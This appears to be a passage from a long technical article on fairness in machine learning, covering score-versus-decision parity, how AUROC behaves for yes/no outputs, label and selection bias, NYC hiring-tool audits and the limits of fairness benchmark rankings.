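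## Whether the output is a score or a decision

Demographic parity can mean that a bank approves two groups at the same rate, or that it gives them the same scores. A model can satisfy either version and badly violate the other. Equal approval rates matter to a bank that decides automatically, but equal scores may matter more where a person makes the final choice, which Defrance and colleagues consider especially likely for decisions with a large effect on someone's life.

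### Equal scores and equal decisions

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, everyone in group A scores 0.51, and everyone in group B scores 0.49. Each group's average score differs from the overall average by only 0.02 in relative terms. But a cutoff of 0.5 approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so each group's approval rate differs from the overall rate by 1 in relative terms.

Two groups can also have equal approval rates but unequal average scores. If half of group A scores 0.95 and half 0.45, while half of group B scores 0.55 and half 0.05, a cutoff of 0.5 approves 50% of each group. The average scores are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, a fairness violation of 0.4 when measured on the scores.

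A model can even have equal average scores and equal approval rates, and become unfair as soon as the bank moves its cutoff. Here are the scores of 100 applicants from each group:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.5 approves 50 people from each. If the bank runs short of money and raises the cutoff to 0.7, it approves 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. If it lowers the cutoff to 0.3, it approves 60 from group A and 90 from group B. Group A's scores are more spread out, so it gets more approvals than group B under a strict cutoff and fewer under a lenient one.

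*AdapFair* (2024) points out that a slight adjustment can change the outcome for many people when their scores are close to the cutoff. For the same reason, a cutoff that gives parity on one dataset may not give it on another.

Other fairness definitions have the same problem. For example, calibrated scores don't guarantee equally precise decisions. If scores are calibrated in both groups, and the approved applicants all score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B, about 90% of those approved in group A will repay but only about 60% in group B.

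Average scores are the right thing to compare for one kind of decision. Some methods treat the score as a probability and draw the decision at random, so an applicant with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of approval. A group's expected approval rate is then its average score, which would be 51% and 49% for the two groups in the first example. But most lenders use a cutoff, and groups with equal average scores can then have very different approval rates.

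### The reversal in ABCFair

In ABCFair, the output type matters most for Error Parity, the package for group-specific thresholds. In the two published tables for soft scores, its AUROC is between 68.0% and 69.6%, compared with 81.2% for the unconstrained model. In the table for hard decisions, its accuracy is between 77.5% and 78.9%, compared with 78.8% for the unconstrained model.

These are the results for demographic parity with parallel groups. The soft limit is about 70% of the unconstrained model's violation (0.17), and the hard limit is 60% of it (0.50):

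| Method | Soft scores: AUROC, limit 0.12 | Hard decisions: accuracy, limit 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| fairret KLproj | 81.2% | none |
| fairret Norm | 79.9% | none |
| Prejudice Remover | 79.2% | none |
| LAFTR | 74.6% | none |
| Error Parity | 68.0% | 78.3% |
| Exponentiated Gradient | 66.3% | 72.3% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 63.0% | none |

The other three methods met neither limit. At the strictest hard limit, 0.10, Error Parity still reached 77.5%, while Exponentiated Gradient fell to 49.6%, about chance level. By contrast, fairret KLproj matched the unconstrained model's AUROC at every soft limit but never got its decisions within 0.30.

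Defrance and colleagues conclude that the type of output significantly affects the trade-off. They say Error Parity and Exponentiated Gradient have low AUROCs because neither method optimises soft scores. That is true, but much of the drop has a simpler cause in how the AUROC works.

### The AUROC of a yes/no output

The AUROC compares a random positive case with a random negative one. If a model outputs only 1 or 0, the positive case gets a 1 with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and the negative case gets a 1 with probability FPR (the false positive rate). The positive case ranks higher with probability

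TPR × (1 − FPR)

They tie if both get a 1 or both get a 0, which has probability

TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)

Ties count as half, so adding the first expression to half of the second gives

AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

Rounding scores to yes or no usually lowers the AUROC, because it discards the order of people on the same side of the cutoff. In the lending example, the bank knows group A's error rates at cutoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. These cutoffs sort applicants into four bands, and the AUROC of the bands is 84.6%. If the bank keeps only the decisions at 0.5, the AUROC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.20)/2, or 80%. The AUROC falls by 4.6 points even though the bank has changed nobody's decision and applied no fairness method.

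Error Parity outputs a yes/no decision rather than a corrected score. Its optimizer works out target error rates for each group, and its source code then compares each person's score with a cutoff and returns 1 or 0. Where one cutoff can't achieve the target rates, the code assigns each person at random to one of two neighbouring cutoffs, or sometimes to a third classifier that ignores the score, and still returns 1 or 0.

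The published figures fit this explanation. Suppose 30% of people have public health insurance, and a yes/no classifier has a true positive rate of 46% and a false positive rate of 7%. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 46% + 0.7 × 93%, or 78.9%, and its AUROC is (1 + 0.46 − 0.07)/2, or 69.5%. The rates are invented, but both results fall within the ranges published for Error Parity. The same good decisions can therefore look excellent when measured by accuracy and poor when measured by AUROC.

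A better baseline for Error Parity would be the AUROC of the unconstrained model's yes/no decisions, which Defrance and colleagues don't report. Since those decisions are about as accurate as Error Parity's at loose limits, their AUROC may also be near 70%, in which case thresholding lowered AUROC by only a point or two.

Error Parity also faces a harder fairness test in the soft tables. Because it outputs ones and zeros, its average score is its rate of positive decisions. With parallel groups, a method that outputs scores starts with a violation of 0.17 and has to remove 29% of it to reach the limit of 0.12, while a method that outputs decisions starts at 0.50 and has to remove 76%.

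The low AUROC is still a useful warning to a hospital that needs risk scores, because the package doesn't supply any. It isn't evidence that group-specific thresholds ruin the scores underneath. The bank could keep M0's scores and move them so that everyone has the same cutoff:

adjusted score = R + 0.5 − t(S)

If the cutoff is 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the adjustment adds 0.1 to every score in group B. A single cutoff of 0.5 then gives the same decisions, and the order within each group doesn't change. ABCFair didn't include such a method, so it can't show how much the adjustment would lower AUROC. The adjustment guarantees parity only at the cutoff the bank chose it for.

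### Why Exponentiated Gradient gives random answers

Exponentiated Gradient produces a randomized classifier, which is a set of ordinary classifiers, each with a probability. For each prediction, the randomized classifier picks one of them at random according to these probabilities and uses its output.

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* describes the training as a game between two players. One chooses classifiers and the other sets a price for violating each fairness constraint:

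1. The first player trains a classifier that minimises errors plus the cost of its violations at current prices.
2. The second player raises the price of every constraint that the new classifier violates and lowers the others.
3. The players repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

The final model mixes the classifiers from all the rounds, so their error rates average out. Suppose one classifier has an accuracy of 79.2% and a true positive rate 14 points higher in group A, and another has an accuracy of 78.0% and a true positive rate 6 points higher in group B. If the bank uses the first for a random 30% of applicants and the second for the rest, the expected gap is 0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 6 = 0, and the expected accuracy is 78.4%. The true positive rates are then exactly equal on average, even if no single classifier the bank could train would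 make them equal.

The drawback is that chance decides some applications. An applicant approved by both classifiers always gets the loan, but one approved only by the second gets it 70% of the time. The documentation for Fairlearn, the package ABCFair uses for this method, warns that repeated predictions for the same data may differ and says this is intended. A rejected applicant could therefore apply again with identical details and succeed, unless the bank stores the first answer.

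In binary classification, Fairlearn's version also returns 1 or 0, so the AUROC formula applies here too and helps to explain an odd pair of results. At the loosest limits, Exponentiated Gradient has a higher AUROC (71.1%) than Error Parity but a much lower accuracy (72.3%). If 30% of people are positive cases, a classifier with a true positive rate of 68% and a false positive rate of 26% would have almost exactly these figures. Such a classifier predicts positive more often than Error Parity does, which helps the AUROC because it gives both error rates equal weight, but hurts accuracy when most people are negative cases. Rounding can't explain the low accuracy itself.

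A benchmark could compute a score from this method by adding up the probabilities of the classifiers that approve a person. In the example, the person whom only the second classifier approves would score 0.7. A group's average score would equal its expected approval rate, so parity in one would mean parity in the other. The score would usually have a higher AUROC than a single random draw, although it can take only a limited number of values.

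### How a model can equalize average scores without changing any decision

The rounding effect explains only half of the reversal, Error Parity's bad results on scores. The other half is that methods that did well on scores failed to equalize decisions. These methods penalize differences in soft scores during training, which doesn't necessarily bring decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 closer together, as the first examples showed.

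ABCFair's combination of measures also leaves a loophole. Suppose M0 is calibrated, so its average scores equal the repayment rates: 0.75 in group A, 0.50 in group B and 0.70 overall. The violation is 1 − 0.50/0.70, or 0.29. Now squeeze every score towards 0.5:

new score = 0.5 + 0.1 × (R − 0.5)

The average score becomes 0.525 for group A, 0.50 for group B and 0.52 overall, and the violation falls to 0.04. Everyone keeps their place in the order, so the AUROC is the same. Everyone also stays on the same side of 0.5, so the bank still approves 65% of group A and 40% of group B. Dividing by the overall mean stops a model from looking fairer by scaling all scores down towards zero, but it doesn't stop a model from looking fairer through a change like this one.

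A fairness penalty can unintentionally encourage a model to squeeze its scores into a narrow range. The prediction loss discourages this because squeezed scores fit the labels badly, so the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty. Squeezing would explain fairret KLproj's results, which combine an undamaged AUROC with average scores that are nearly equal between groups and decisions that are not. The results are also consistent with a more useful correction that happens not to equalize decisions at the cutoff. ABCFair measures soft scores only by AUROC, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A measure that depends on the size of the scores, such as the prediction loss on test data, would help show which is correct.

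### Making whole score distributions equal

A bank that doesn't know its future cutoff needs a stronger condition than equal averages. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls it strong demographic parity, and it requires the score to be independent of the group:

P(R > t | S = a) = P(R > t | S = b), for every cutoff t

If a model's scores have the same distribution in every group, the groups have equal average scores and equal approval rates wherever a bank sets a common cutoff. This condition also suits insurance, where a company may turn a score into a price without using a cutoff.

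Researchers often measure departures from strong parity with the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest version, this is the average distance that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, it also equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all cutoffs. In the table of 200 applicants, the gap is 30 points for cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and zero elsewhere. The distance is therefore 0.12, even though both groups have the same average score.

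Strong parity holds exactly when the Wasserstein distance is zero, as *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) states for the squared distance. For yes/no outcomes, *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that its distance-based measure is equivalent to the ordinary gap in approval rates.

A small distance is much less reassuring than a distance of zero. If everyone in group A scores 0.51 and everyone in group B scores 0.49, the distance is only 0.02, because the gap between the groups is 100 points but covers a very narrow range of cutoffs. Compressing the scores into a smaller range also shrinks the distance. The largest gap over all cutoffs avoids both problems, because it is 100 points in this example and compression can't change it. It depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it a better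 measure to report with the AUROC than a comparison of averages.

If the bank knows each applicant's group, it can repair the scores directly. It finds an applicant's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages the results. Statisticians call the resulting common distribution a Wasserstein barycenter. For the 200 applicants, with both groups weighted equally and ties broken at random, the repair works like this:

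| Rank within group | Score in group A | Score in group B | Repaired score, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 11–40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 41–50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 51–60 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 61–90 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 91–100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the repair, any common cutoff approves the same number from each group, but the scores lose their calibration. Calibrated scores average to the group's base rate, so if 75% of group A and 50% of group B repay, no set of scores can be calibrated in both groups and have equal averages. A repaired score of 0.7 no longer means a 70% chance of repaying. A bank that only ranks applicants may accept that, but a doctor who reads the score as a patient's actual risk could make worse decisions. This is a serious drawback because soft scores are most useful in settings like the doctor's.

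This repair needs S at decision time. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, developed a method that doesn't. It starts from two models, one that predicts the outcome from an applicant's features and one that predicts the group. It then allows only a fixed grid of scores and requires, for every score v on the grid and every group s,

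| P(score = v | S = s) − P(score = v) | ≤ ε

This replaces a condition on whole distributions with a finite list of simple conditions. For each applicant, the method draws a score at random from the grid. Scores close to the original prediction are more likely to be drawn, and the method adjusts the odds according to which group the applicant probably belongs to. Learning these adjustments requires only the features of additional applicants, not their outcomes or groups.

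A finer grid allows more accurate scores but adds more conditions. The tolerance also accumulates across the grid. With 21 possible scores and ε = 0.01, a group's approval rate at some cutoff could differ from the overall rate by as much as 10 percentage points, because ten differences of 0.01 can all be in the same direction.

Chzhen and colleagues also use a smoothing parameter, β, that makes the best solution easier to find. They prove that smoothing adds at most ln(m)/β to the expected squared error, where m is the number of scores on the grid. For m = 21 and β = 1,000, this bound is about 0.003. Their guarantees cover both fairness and accuracy, which earlier methods for this problem lacked. But two identical applicants can receive different scores, which may be hard to defend to them.

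### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers both scores and decisions. It forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted the law's detailed rules in April 2023, and CIO Dive reported that enforcement would begin on July 5 of that year. The auditor must be independent, which according to JD Supra excludes anyone who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

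For tools that select candidates, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divide it by the rate of the most selected category to get an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. For tools that score candidates, auditors use a scoring rate instead. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*, a law firm's summary, adds that audits must cover intersectional categories and state how many candidates the calculations leave out. The law requires employers to publish a summary of the results but sets no minimum ratio.

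The scoring rate is the share of a category's candidates who score above the median for the whole sample. The rule thus turns scores into decisions by using the median as a cutoff. This reveals some gaps that barely show in average scores. If all candidates in group A score 0.51 and all those in group B score 0.49, the ratio of average scores is 0.96, but the ratio of scoring rates is zero.

Using the median is also a weakness of the rule, because employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose the 200 people in the earlier table are job candidates. The median is 0.5, and half of each group scores above it, so the tool has a perfect impact ratio of 1. An employer that interviews only the top quarter, everyone with a score of 0.8, will invite 40 people from group A and 10 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.25, far below four-fifths. An employer can discover this before using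 the tool by repeating the audit at the cutoff it plans to apply, and at a few cutoffs on either side in case the number of vacancies changes.

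## Which labels are used to judge accuracy

A benchmark counts a prediction as correct if it matches the label in the dataset. This is reasonable when the label is an observed fact, such as whether a borrower repaid. It is riskier when the label is someone's judgement, such as a manager's opinion of a job applicant, because the judgement may contain the bias that a fairness method is meant to remove. If the method corrects for that bias and its prediction differs from the label, the benchmark counts the prediction as an error.

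### How wrong labels reverse a comparison

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, 50 people have a degree, of whom 40 are qualified, and 50 have no degree, of whom 10 are qualified. Past managers labelled group A correctly, but they marked half of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified, with or without a degree:

| Group B | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
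|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| No degree | 50 | 10 | 5 |

An unconstrained model trained on these records selects the degree holders in group A and nobody in group B, where even a degree holder has only a 40% chance of a positive label. The alternative is a simple rule that selects everyone with a degree:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on corrected labels |
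|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 50 | 0 | 77.5% | 65.0% |
| Degree rule | 50 | 50 | 72.5% | 80.0% |

No model that uses only these features can be more accurate than the degree rule. But the rule selects 20 qualified people whom the managers had marked as unqualified, and all 20 count as mistakes when judged against the recorded labels. A benchmark based on those labels would show that fairness lowered accuracy by five points, when it actually raised accuracy by fifteen.

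The employer can't tell from the records alone which accuracy column to believe. If the managers had been right and only 25 people in group B were qualified, the records would look the same, and the unconstrained model would be better.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) accuse fairness researchers of inconsistency for citing biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then judging the models on those same labels. They simulated a version of the COMPAS data with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when judged on the biased labels but more accurate when judged on the unbiased ones.

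Their simulation assumes that the unbiased labels don't depend on group membership, and they warn that their conclusions may not apply where that assumption is false. Even where it is true, fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that decides at random is also fair.

### Label bias and selection bias

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways data can misrepresent a fair world. One is label bias, where everyone is in the data but some labels are wrong. The paper's example is a US healthcare algorithm that used past costs as a measure of medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

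Under selection bias, the labels are right but some people are missing. Favier and colleagues suspect this happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The data behind the tax administration's fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been quicker to report people of other nationalities.

The employer's example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the managers' labels were all correct, but half of group B's qualified applicants never entered the data. That leaves 30 degree holders, 20 of them qualified, and 45 people without a degree, 5 of them qualified. These are the degree rule's rates as the employer would measure them:

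| | Group A | Group B, wrong labels | Group B, missing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |

Demographic parity works under label bias because a wrong label doesn't change whom the rule selects. But when people are missing from the data, the best rule appears unfair by 10 points. To close that gap by selecting more of group B, the employer would have to accept a sixth of its members without a degree. In the full population, the employer would then select 58% of group B and 50% of group A, and accuracy in group B would fall from 80% to 75%. An unconstrained model would have avoided this by learning the degree rule, because two-thirds of the remaining degree holders are qualified.

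Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection bias harms only one group, the correct model still shows a gap in selection rates on the biased sample, unless the features carry no information about the label. They use this to explain another result from Wick and colleagues, in which methods that enforced parity on the training data overshot under selection bias.

One method in that experiment did not overshoot. Wick and colleagues calculated its fairness penalty on separate, unlabelled data free of selection bias. The employer could do something similar by comparing selection rates among all applicants, including those without a label. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation and objected that every experiment used synthetic data.

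Reweighing should suit selection bias. In the example, doubling the weight of group B's qualified applicants restores the original proportions exactly. Yet in Favier and colleagues' simulations, averaged over ten repetitions, reweighing did worse than they expected even under selection bias. They suspect that the random forests they used respond weakly to weights. Adversarial debiasing gave the best results under label bias but treated the groups unequally under selection bias, as the theory predicts for a method that equalizes selection rates.

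### When a fairness constraint raises true accuracy

In the table of rates, only the true positive rate is equal across groups under both kinds of bias. If mislabelling or omission affects qualified people at random, it removes the same share of those the rule selects as of those it rejects, so the true positive rate stays the same. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) uses this to prove that training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the true data.

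For label bias alone, their condition is

(1 − r) × (1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η) × (1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is group B's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best classifier on the true labels, and ν is the share of group B's qualified people who are recorded as unqualified. The employer has r = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, which gives 0.2, so the constraint recovers the degree rule. A constrained model can't reject all of group B without also rejecting all of group A, and because group A's labels are correct, that would add too many recorded errors. If the condition fails, rejecting everyone has the lowest recorded error.

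With the other numbers unchanged, the condition holds as long as ν is below 75%. But if ν is below 37.5%, most of group B's degree holders still have positive labels, and the unconstrained model already learns the degree rule. The constraint therefore raises true accuracy only when the managers mislabelled between 37.5% and 75% of group B's qualified applicants.

The proof also assumes that:

- both groups have the same true share of qualified people
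- the best classifier makes errors at the same rate in both groups, spread evenly across applicants
- mislabelling and omission strike group B's qualified people at random, whatever their other features
- the training data are unlimited.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and is also robust in a sense defined in the proof.

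Other constraints recover the best classifier less often. Equalized odds works when people are missing from the data but not when labels are wrong, because wrong labels make the degree rule's measured false positive rates differ between the groups (20% and 40%). Blum and Stangl seem to be mistaken in calling demographic parity inadequate under label bias. The degree rule selects half of each group whatever the labels are, and in their model demographic parity succeeds under the same condition as equal opportunity.

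Reweighting can correct for wrong labels or missing people alone but may fail when both occur. In Blum and Stangl's example, a quarter of group B is qualified, half of those people have the wrong label, and two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the data. A quarter of the remaining labels are still positive, so reweighting makes no correction.

If the groups truly differ, a constraint can lower accuracy even with perfect labels, as the earlier hiring example showed for demographic parity.

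These results don't rule out group-specific thresholds. Favier and colleagues show that, in their model of bias, correcting the scores amounts to choosing a different cutoff for each group. For example, a cutoff of 0.3 for group B, whose degree holders score 0.4, would reproduce the degree rule. But several explanations of the bias can fit the same records, and each may imply a different cutoff. Cruz and Hardt choose cutoffs for accuracy on the recorded labels, which assumes that those labels are correct.

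### A dataset with two labels for each student

Real data rarely come with a corrected label. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, Lenders and Calders (2023) created a dual-label dataset by adding biased labels to existing records of high school students. The less biased label is whether the student passed an exam. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022), they justify this choice on the grounds that every student had the chance to prove their ability, unlike a rejected job applicant.

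The biased labels came from 107 volunteers, as Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, describes. Each volunteer saw profiles of four boys and four girls, with a name and details such as study time and alcohol consumption, then ranked the eight students and guessed their grades. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school, which an earlier experiment had shown could trigger bias. Lenders turned the guesses into pass or fail labels, marking the two lowest-ranked students in each set as fails and the two highest as passes:

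| | Girls (428) | Boys (428) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 84.3% | 80.8% |
| Labelled as a pass by volunteers | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| Labelled as a fail, among those who passed | 15.0% | 30.3% |

The true pass rates are similar, as the theory requires, but the mistakes aren't random. They are especially common for students who studied less than two hours, a group with many more boys than girls. This makes the data more realistic than most simulations, but it also means Blum and Stangl's guarantee doesn't apply.

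Lenders trained models on the guesses and tested four fairness methods. Massaging, which changes some training labels, and exponentiated gradient looked effective when judged on the guesses. When judged on the exam results, they narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than a model with no fairness method. Lenders calls this window dressing, because the methods passed more boys but not necessarily the right ones. The evidence is a little unclear because the same discussion describes the model without a fairness method as the least accurate. Situation testing, which looks for discrimination by comparing similar people, did better, especially with logistic regression.

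### The SchoolPerformance result in ABCFair

These 856 records are ABCFair's SchoolPerformance dataset. Defrance and colleagues trained every model on the volunteers' guesses. Fairer models were less accurate, as usual, when judged against those guesses, but more accurate when judged against the exam results. The methods with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the exam results.

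As far as Defrance and colleagues know, this is the first real-data benchmark of its kind, and the direction of the result fits the theory. But part of the gain may come just from passing more students, because the volunteers predicted too few passes for both sexes. With the labels in the table, a model that copied every guess perfectly would match 78.6% of the exam results. A model that passed everyone would match 82.6%, with no gap between any groups. A fairness method could therefore improve on both measures without getting any better at telling who deserved to pass. The AUROC on the exam results would help separate these explanations, because passing more students doesn't raise it unless the scores also rank students more accurately.

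The sample is also small. If a fifth of the records were in the test set, accuracy on one split would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, enough to change the ranking of methods that perform similarly. Some students may appear twice, once for mathematics and once for Portuguese, so a random split could put the same person in both the training and test data.

The exam results aren't free of bias either. Lenders argues only that they are fair between boys and girls, and warns that some families may have paid for private lessons. Private lessons are a more obvious problem for ABCFair, which also uses parents' education as a sensitive feature.

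The reversal may not hold for the census tasks that dominate both ABCFair and Cruz and Hardt's study. Defrance and colleagues believe those tasks have other biases but no label bias, because their labels record facts such as whether someone has public health insurance.

### Newer tests and missing outcomes

Researchers can also add a known bias to real data, an approach between simulating data and collecting new labels. Legast, Fouss and Calders started from datasets with little discrimination and added controlled amounts of label and selection bias. The type of bias and other characteristics of the dataset both affected how well reweighing, massaging and removing the sensitive feature worked, so knowing the type of bias is not enough to choose a method.

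*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) also simulates several types of bias, but it compares lending policies rather than bias-mitigation methods, so its results don't rank those methods. Most of the policies decide which uncertain applicants to try out. This helps fill a gap in the bank's labels, because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. In the simplest policy, the bank lends to a random sample of applicants near the cutoff and adds the outcomes to its training data. It gets true labels for people it would otherwise have turned down, but it also takes on some extra defaults and leaves some decisions to chance.

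## What rankings by dataset can and cannot tell a practitioner

Most benchmarks still rank bias-mitigation methods separately for each dataset, and this has advantages. Anyone can download the same public records and repeat the comparison. A method that does badly on one dataset after another is probably weak. How much a method can achieve also depends on the dataset's sample size, label bias and differences in outcomes between groups.

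A lender or hospital has to choose a method for its own data, which no benchmark includes, so it needs to know how well a ranking on another dataset predicts the ranking on its own.

### Early comparisons

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested four fairness methods against ordinary models on five datasets: Adult, German credit, two versions of COMPAS, and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. Each method's results also varied widely across ten random splits of the data, so Friedler and colleagues advised researchers to report results from several splits.

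Data preparation mattered too. One method, the Disparate Impact Remover, was consistently more accurate with a support vector machine when sensitive features were reduced to two categories (such as white and non-white) than when every category was kept. A ranking can therefore depend on how sensitive features were coded, which a practitioner can't tell from the dataset's name.

They also found that many fairness measures rose and fell together, especially those that compare error rates between groups. A method that did well on one measure therefore often did well on another, which is more encouraging for rankings.

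Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairea*, asked a more basic question, which was whether fairness methods do better than damaging a model at random. They introduced the crude baseline that later appeared in tests of intersectional groups. In the lending example, the most common outcome is repayment, so the baseline approves a random share m of applicants whatever their scores. For the unconstrained model M0, this gives

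accuracy = (1 − m) × 79.2% + m × 70%

gap in true positive rates = (1 − m) × 14 points

To match M1's gap of 8 points, m has to be 43%, which lowers accuracy to 75.3%. M1 is 78.6% accurate, so it passes easily. M3 also passes, with 77.5% against 75.9%, even though M1 is both fairer and more accurate, so the test can show that a method isn't worth using but not which method is best.

Hort and colleagues used their benchmark, Fairea, to test 12 widely studied bias-mitigation methods, which failed in 49% of cases. In 34% of cases, the method made the model both less accurate and more biased. In the other 15%, it gave a worse trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the baseline.

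*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 17 methods, some of them versions of the same method with different targets. The study used five datasets, seven types of model and 50 repetitions of every run. Three datasets had two sensitive attributes, and the study corrected for one attribute at a time, which made eight tasks in total. The methods significantly reduced predictive performance in 53% of scenarios and significantly improved fairness in only 46%.

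For each task, they compared the methods 105 times, once for every combination of model type, performance measure and fairness measure. These methods came first most often, with ties allowed:

| Task | Most frequent winner | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | Prejudice Remover and reject option classification (tied) | 20% |
| Adult, by race | Disparate Impact Remover | 46% |
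| COMPAS, by sex | Optimized Pre-processing | 77% |
| COMPAS, by race | Fairway | 66% |
| German credit, by sex | Meta Fair Classifier | 63% |
| German credit, by age | Meta Fair Classifier | 67% |
| Bank marketing, by age | Calibrated equalized odds | 57% |
| Healthcare use, by race | Reject option classification | 39% |

On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, the best method for sex differs from the best method for race, so "the best method on Adult" is too vague to be useful unless the protected attribute is also named.

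Fairway removes ambiguous training records and then searches for model settings that balance performance and fairness. Across all tasks, it came first most often, in 30% of comparisons, while reweighing came first in only 13%. But in 77% of individual runs, reweighing either improved both fairness and performance or beat the crude baseline, a higher share than any other method. A company that can test many methods might start with Fairway, but reweighing would be safer for a company that can try only one.

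### FairGround

Simson and colleagues thought such comparisons used too few datasets, so they built FairGround, a larger collection of 44 datasets with between 118 and more than 3.2 million records each. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States. The comparison of 5,440 models described earlier took its 136 scenarios from FairGround and used a plain logistic regression as the baseline.

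Of the seven fairness methods, Learning Fair Representations and the Disparate Impact Remover work by pre-processing. Adversarial debiasing, Meta Fair Classifier, grid search, and the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues are in-processing methods, and the seventh is a post-processing method. Some of the seven accept only two groups, so Simson and colleagues reduced every sensitive attribute to two values.

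Learning Fair Representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions changed considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. Many interventions changed a fairness or performance measure by 0.01 or less. If every method in a scenario has such a small effect, their order means little. Some runs produced no result because they took too long. Others produced none because Learning Fair Representations failed to converge or gave everyone the same label.

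The choice of datasets affected which methods looked useful. On the three most popular datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German credit), the Disparate Impact Remover, the subgroup method and the post-processing method never came first on either fairness measure. In the full collection, each was the best method on at least one dataset. A researcher who tested only the popular datasets might have dismissed all three methods.

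To try to explain the differences, Simson and colleagues then calculated 27 properties of each scenario, such as its size and share of missing values, and trained a random forest for each method to predict the method's effect from those properties. The forests accounted for a substantial part of the variation. For the equalized odds measure, how well the other features predict the sensitive attribute was influential for every method. The difference in base rates between groups was important for some methods and negligible for others. The effect of adversarial debiasing depended more on the mix of column types in the data, such as the share with yes/no values.

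These results are a good reason to choose a benchmark by its measured properties rather than its name, which may not even indicate its size. "Bank", one of the most common datasets in fairness research, can mean any of four datasets with between 4,119 and 45,211 records. A lender with 40,000 loans may learn more from a dataset of similar size and base rates than from the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records.

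The evidence for this approach is still limited. A lender can't choose a method just by knowing that a property is influential. The 44 datasets come from only about 22 sources, and several are versions of the same data. A forest could therefore seem to predict well because its training data included a near-copy of the test scenario. Testing it on entirely new sources would show whether this is the case.

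Two details also make the published rankings harder to interpret. Simson and colleagues describe the post-processing method as group-specific thresholds in one place and list it as calibrated equalized odds, a different method, in another. Their formula for equalized odds compares only true positive rates, which is the definition of equal opportunity. They describe the results as illustrative, and the collection may be more useful than this first ranking.

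### How a ranking can mislead

A dataset's name does not specify most of the problem setting. FairGround's rankings apply to two groups and yes/no decisions, with logistic regression as the underlying model for pre- and post-processing methods. They may not hold in other settings.

Averages can also combine goals that conflict. In Chen and colleagues' study, Learning Fair Representations had the best average rank for demographic parity (2) and the worst for equal error rates between groups (15). Averaging its ranks on all four fairness measures gives 5.5, which would put it second among the 17 methods. A practitioner who needs equal error rates and chose it based on that average would be using the method that ranked worst on that measure.

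The fairness metric a method targets also matters. Chen and colleagues tested a version of reject option classification that targets demographic parity. It made both fairness and accuracy worse in 1.3% of runs when fairness was measured by demographic parity, but in 22.6% when it was measured by the average gap in true and false positive rates.

Missing results can also change the ranking. Optimized Pre-processing, which randomly alters features and labels according to learned probabilities, couldn't run on two of the five datasets because the software didn't support them. Its overall score of 20%, the fourth highest, is an average over the six tasks where it ran. Counting the two missing tasks as losses would lower its score to about 16% and its rank to ninth. Both figures are valid, so a practitioner needs to know which one the ranking uses.

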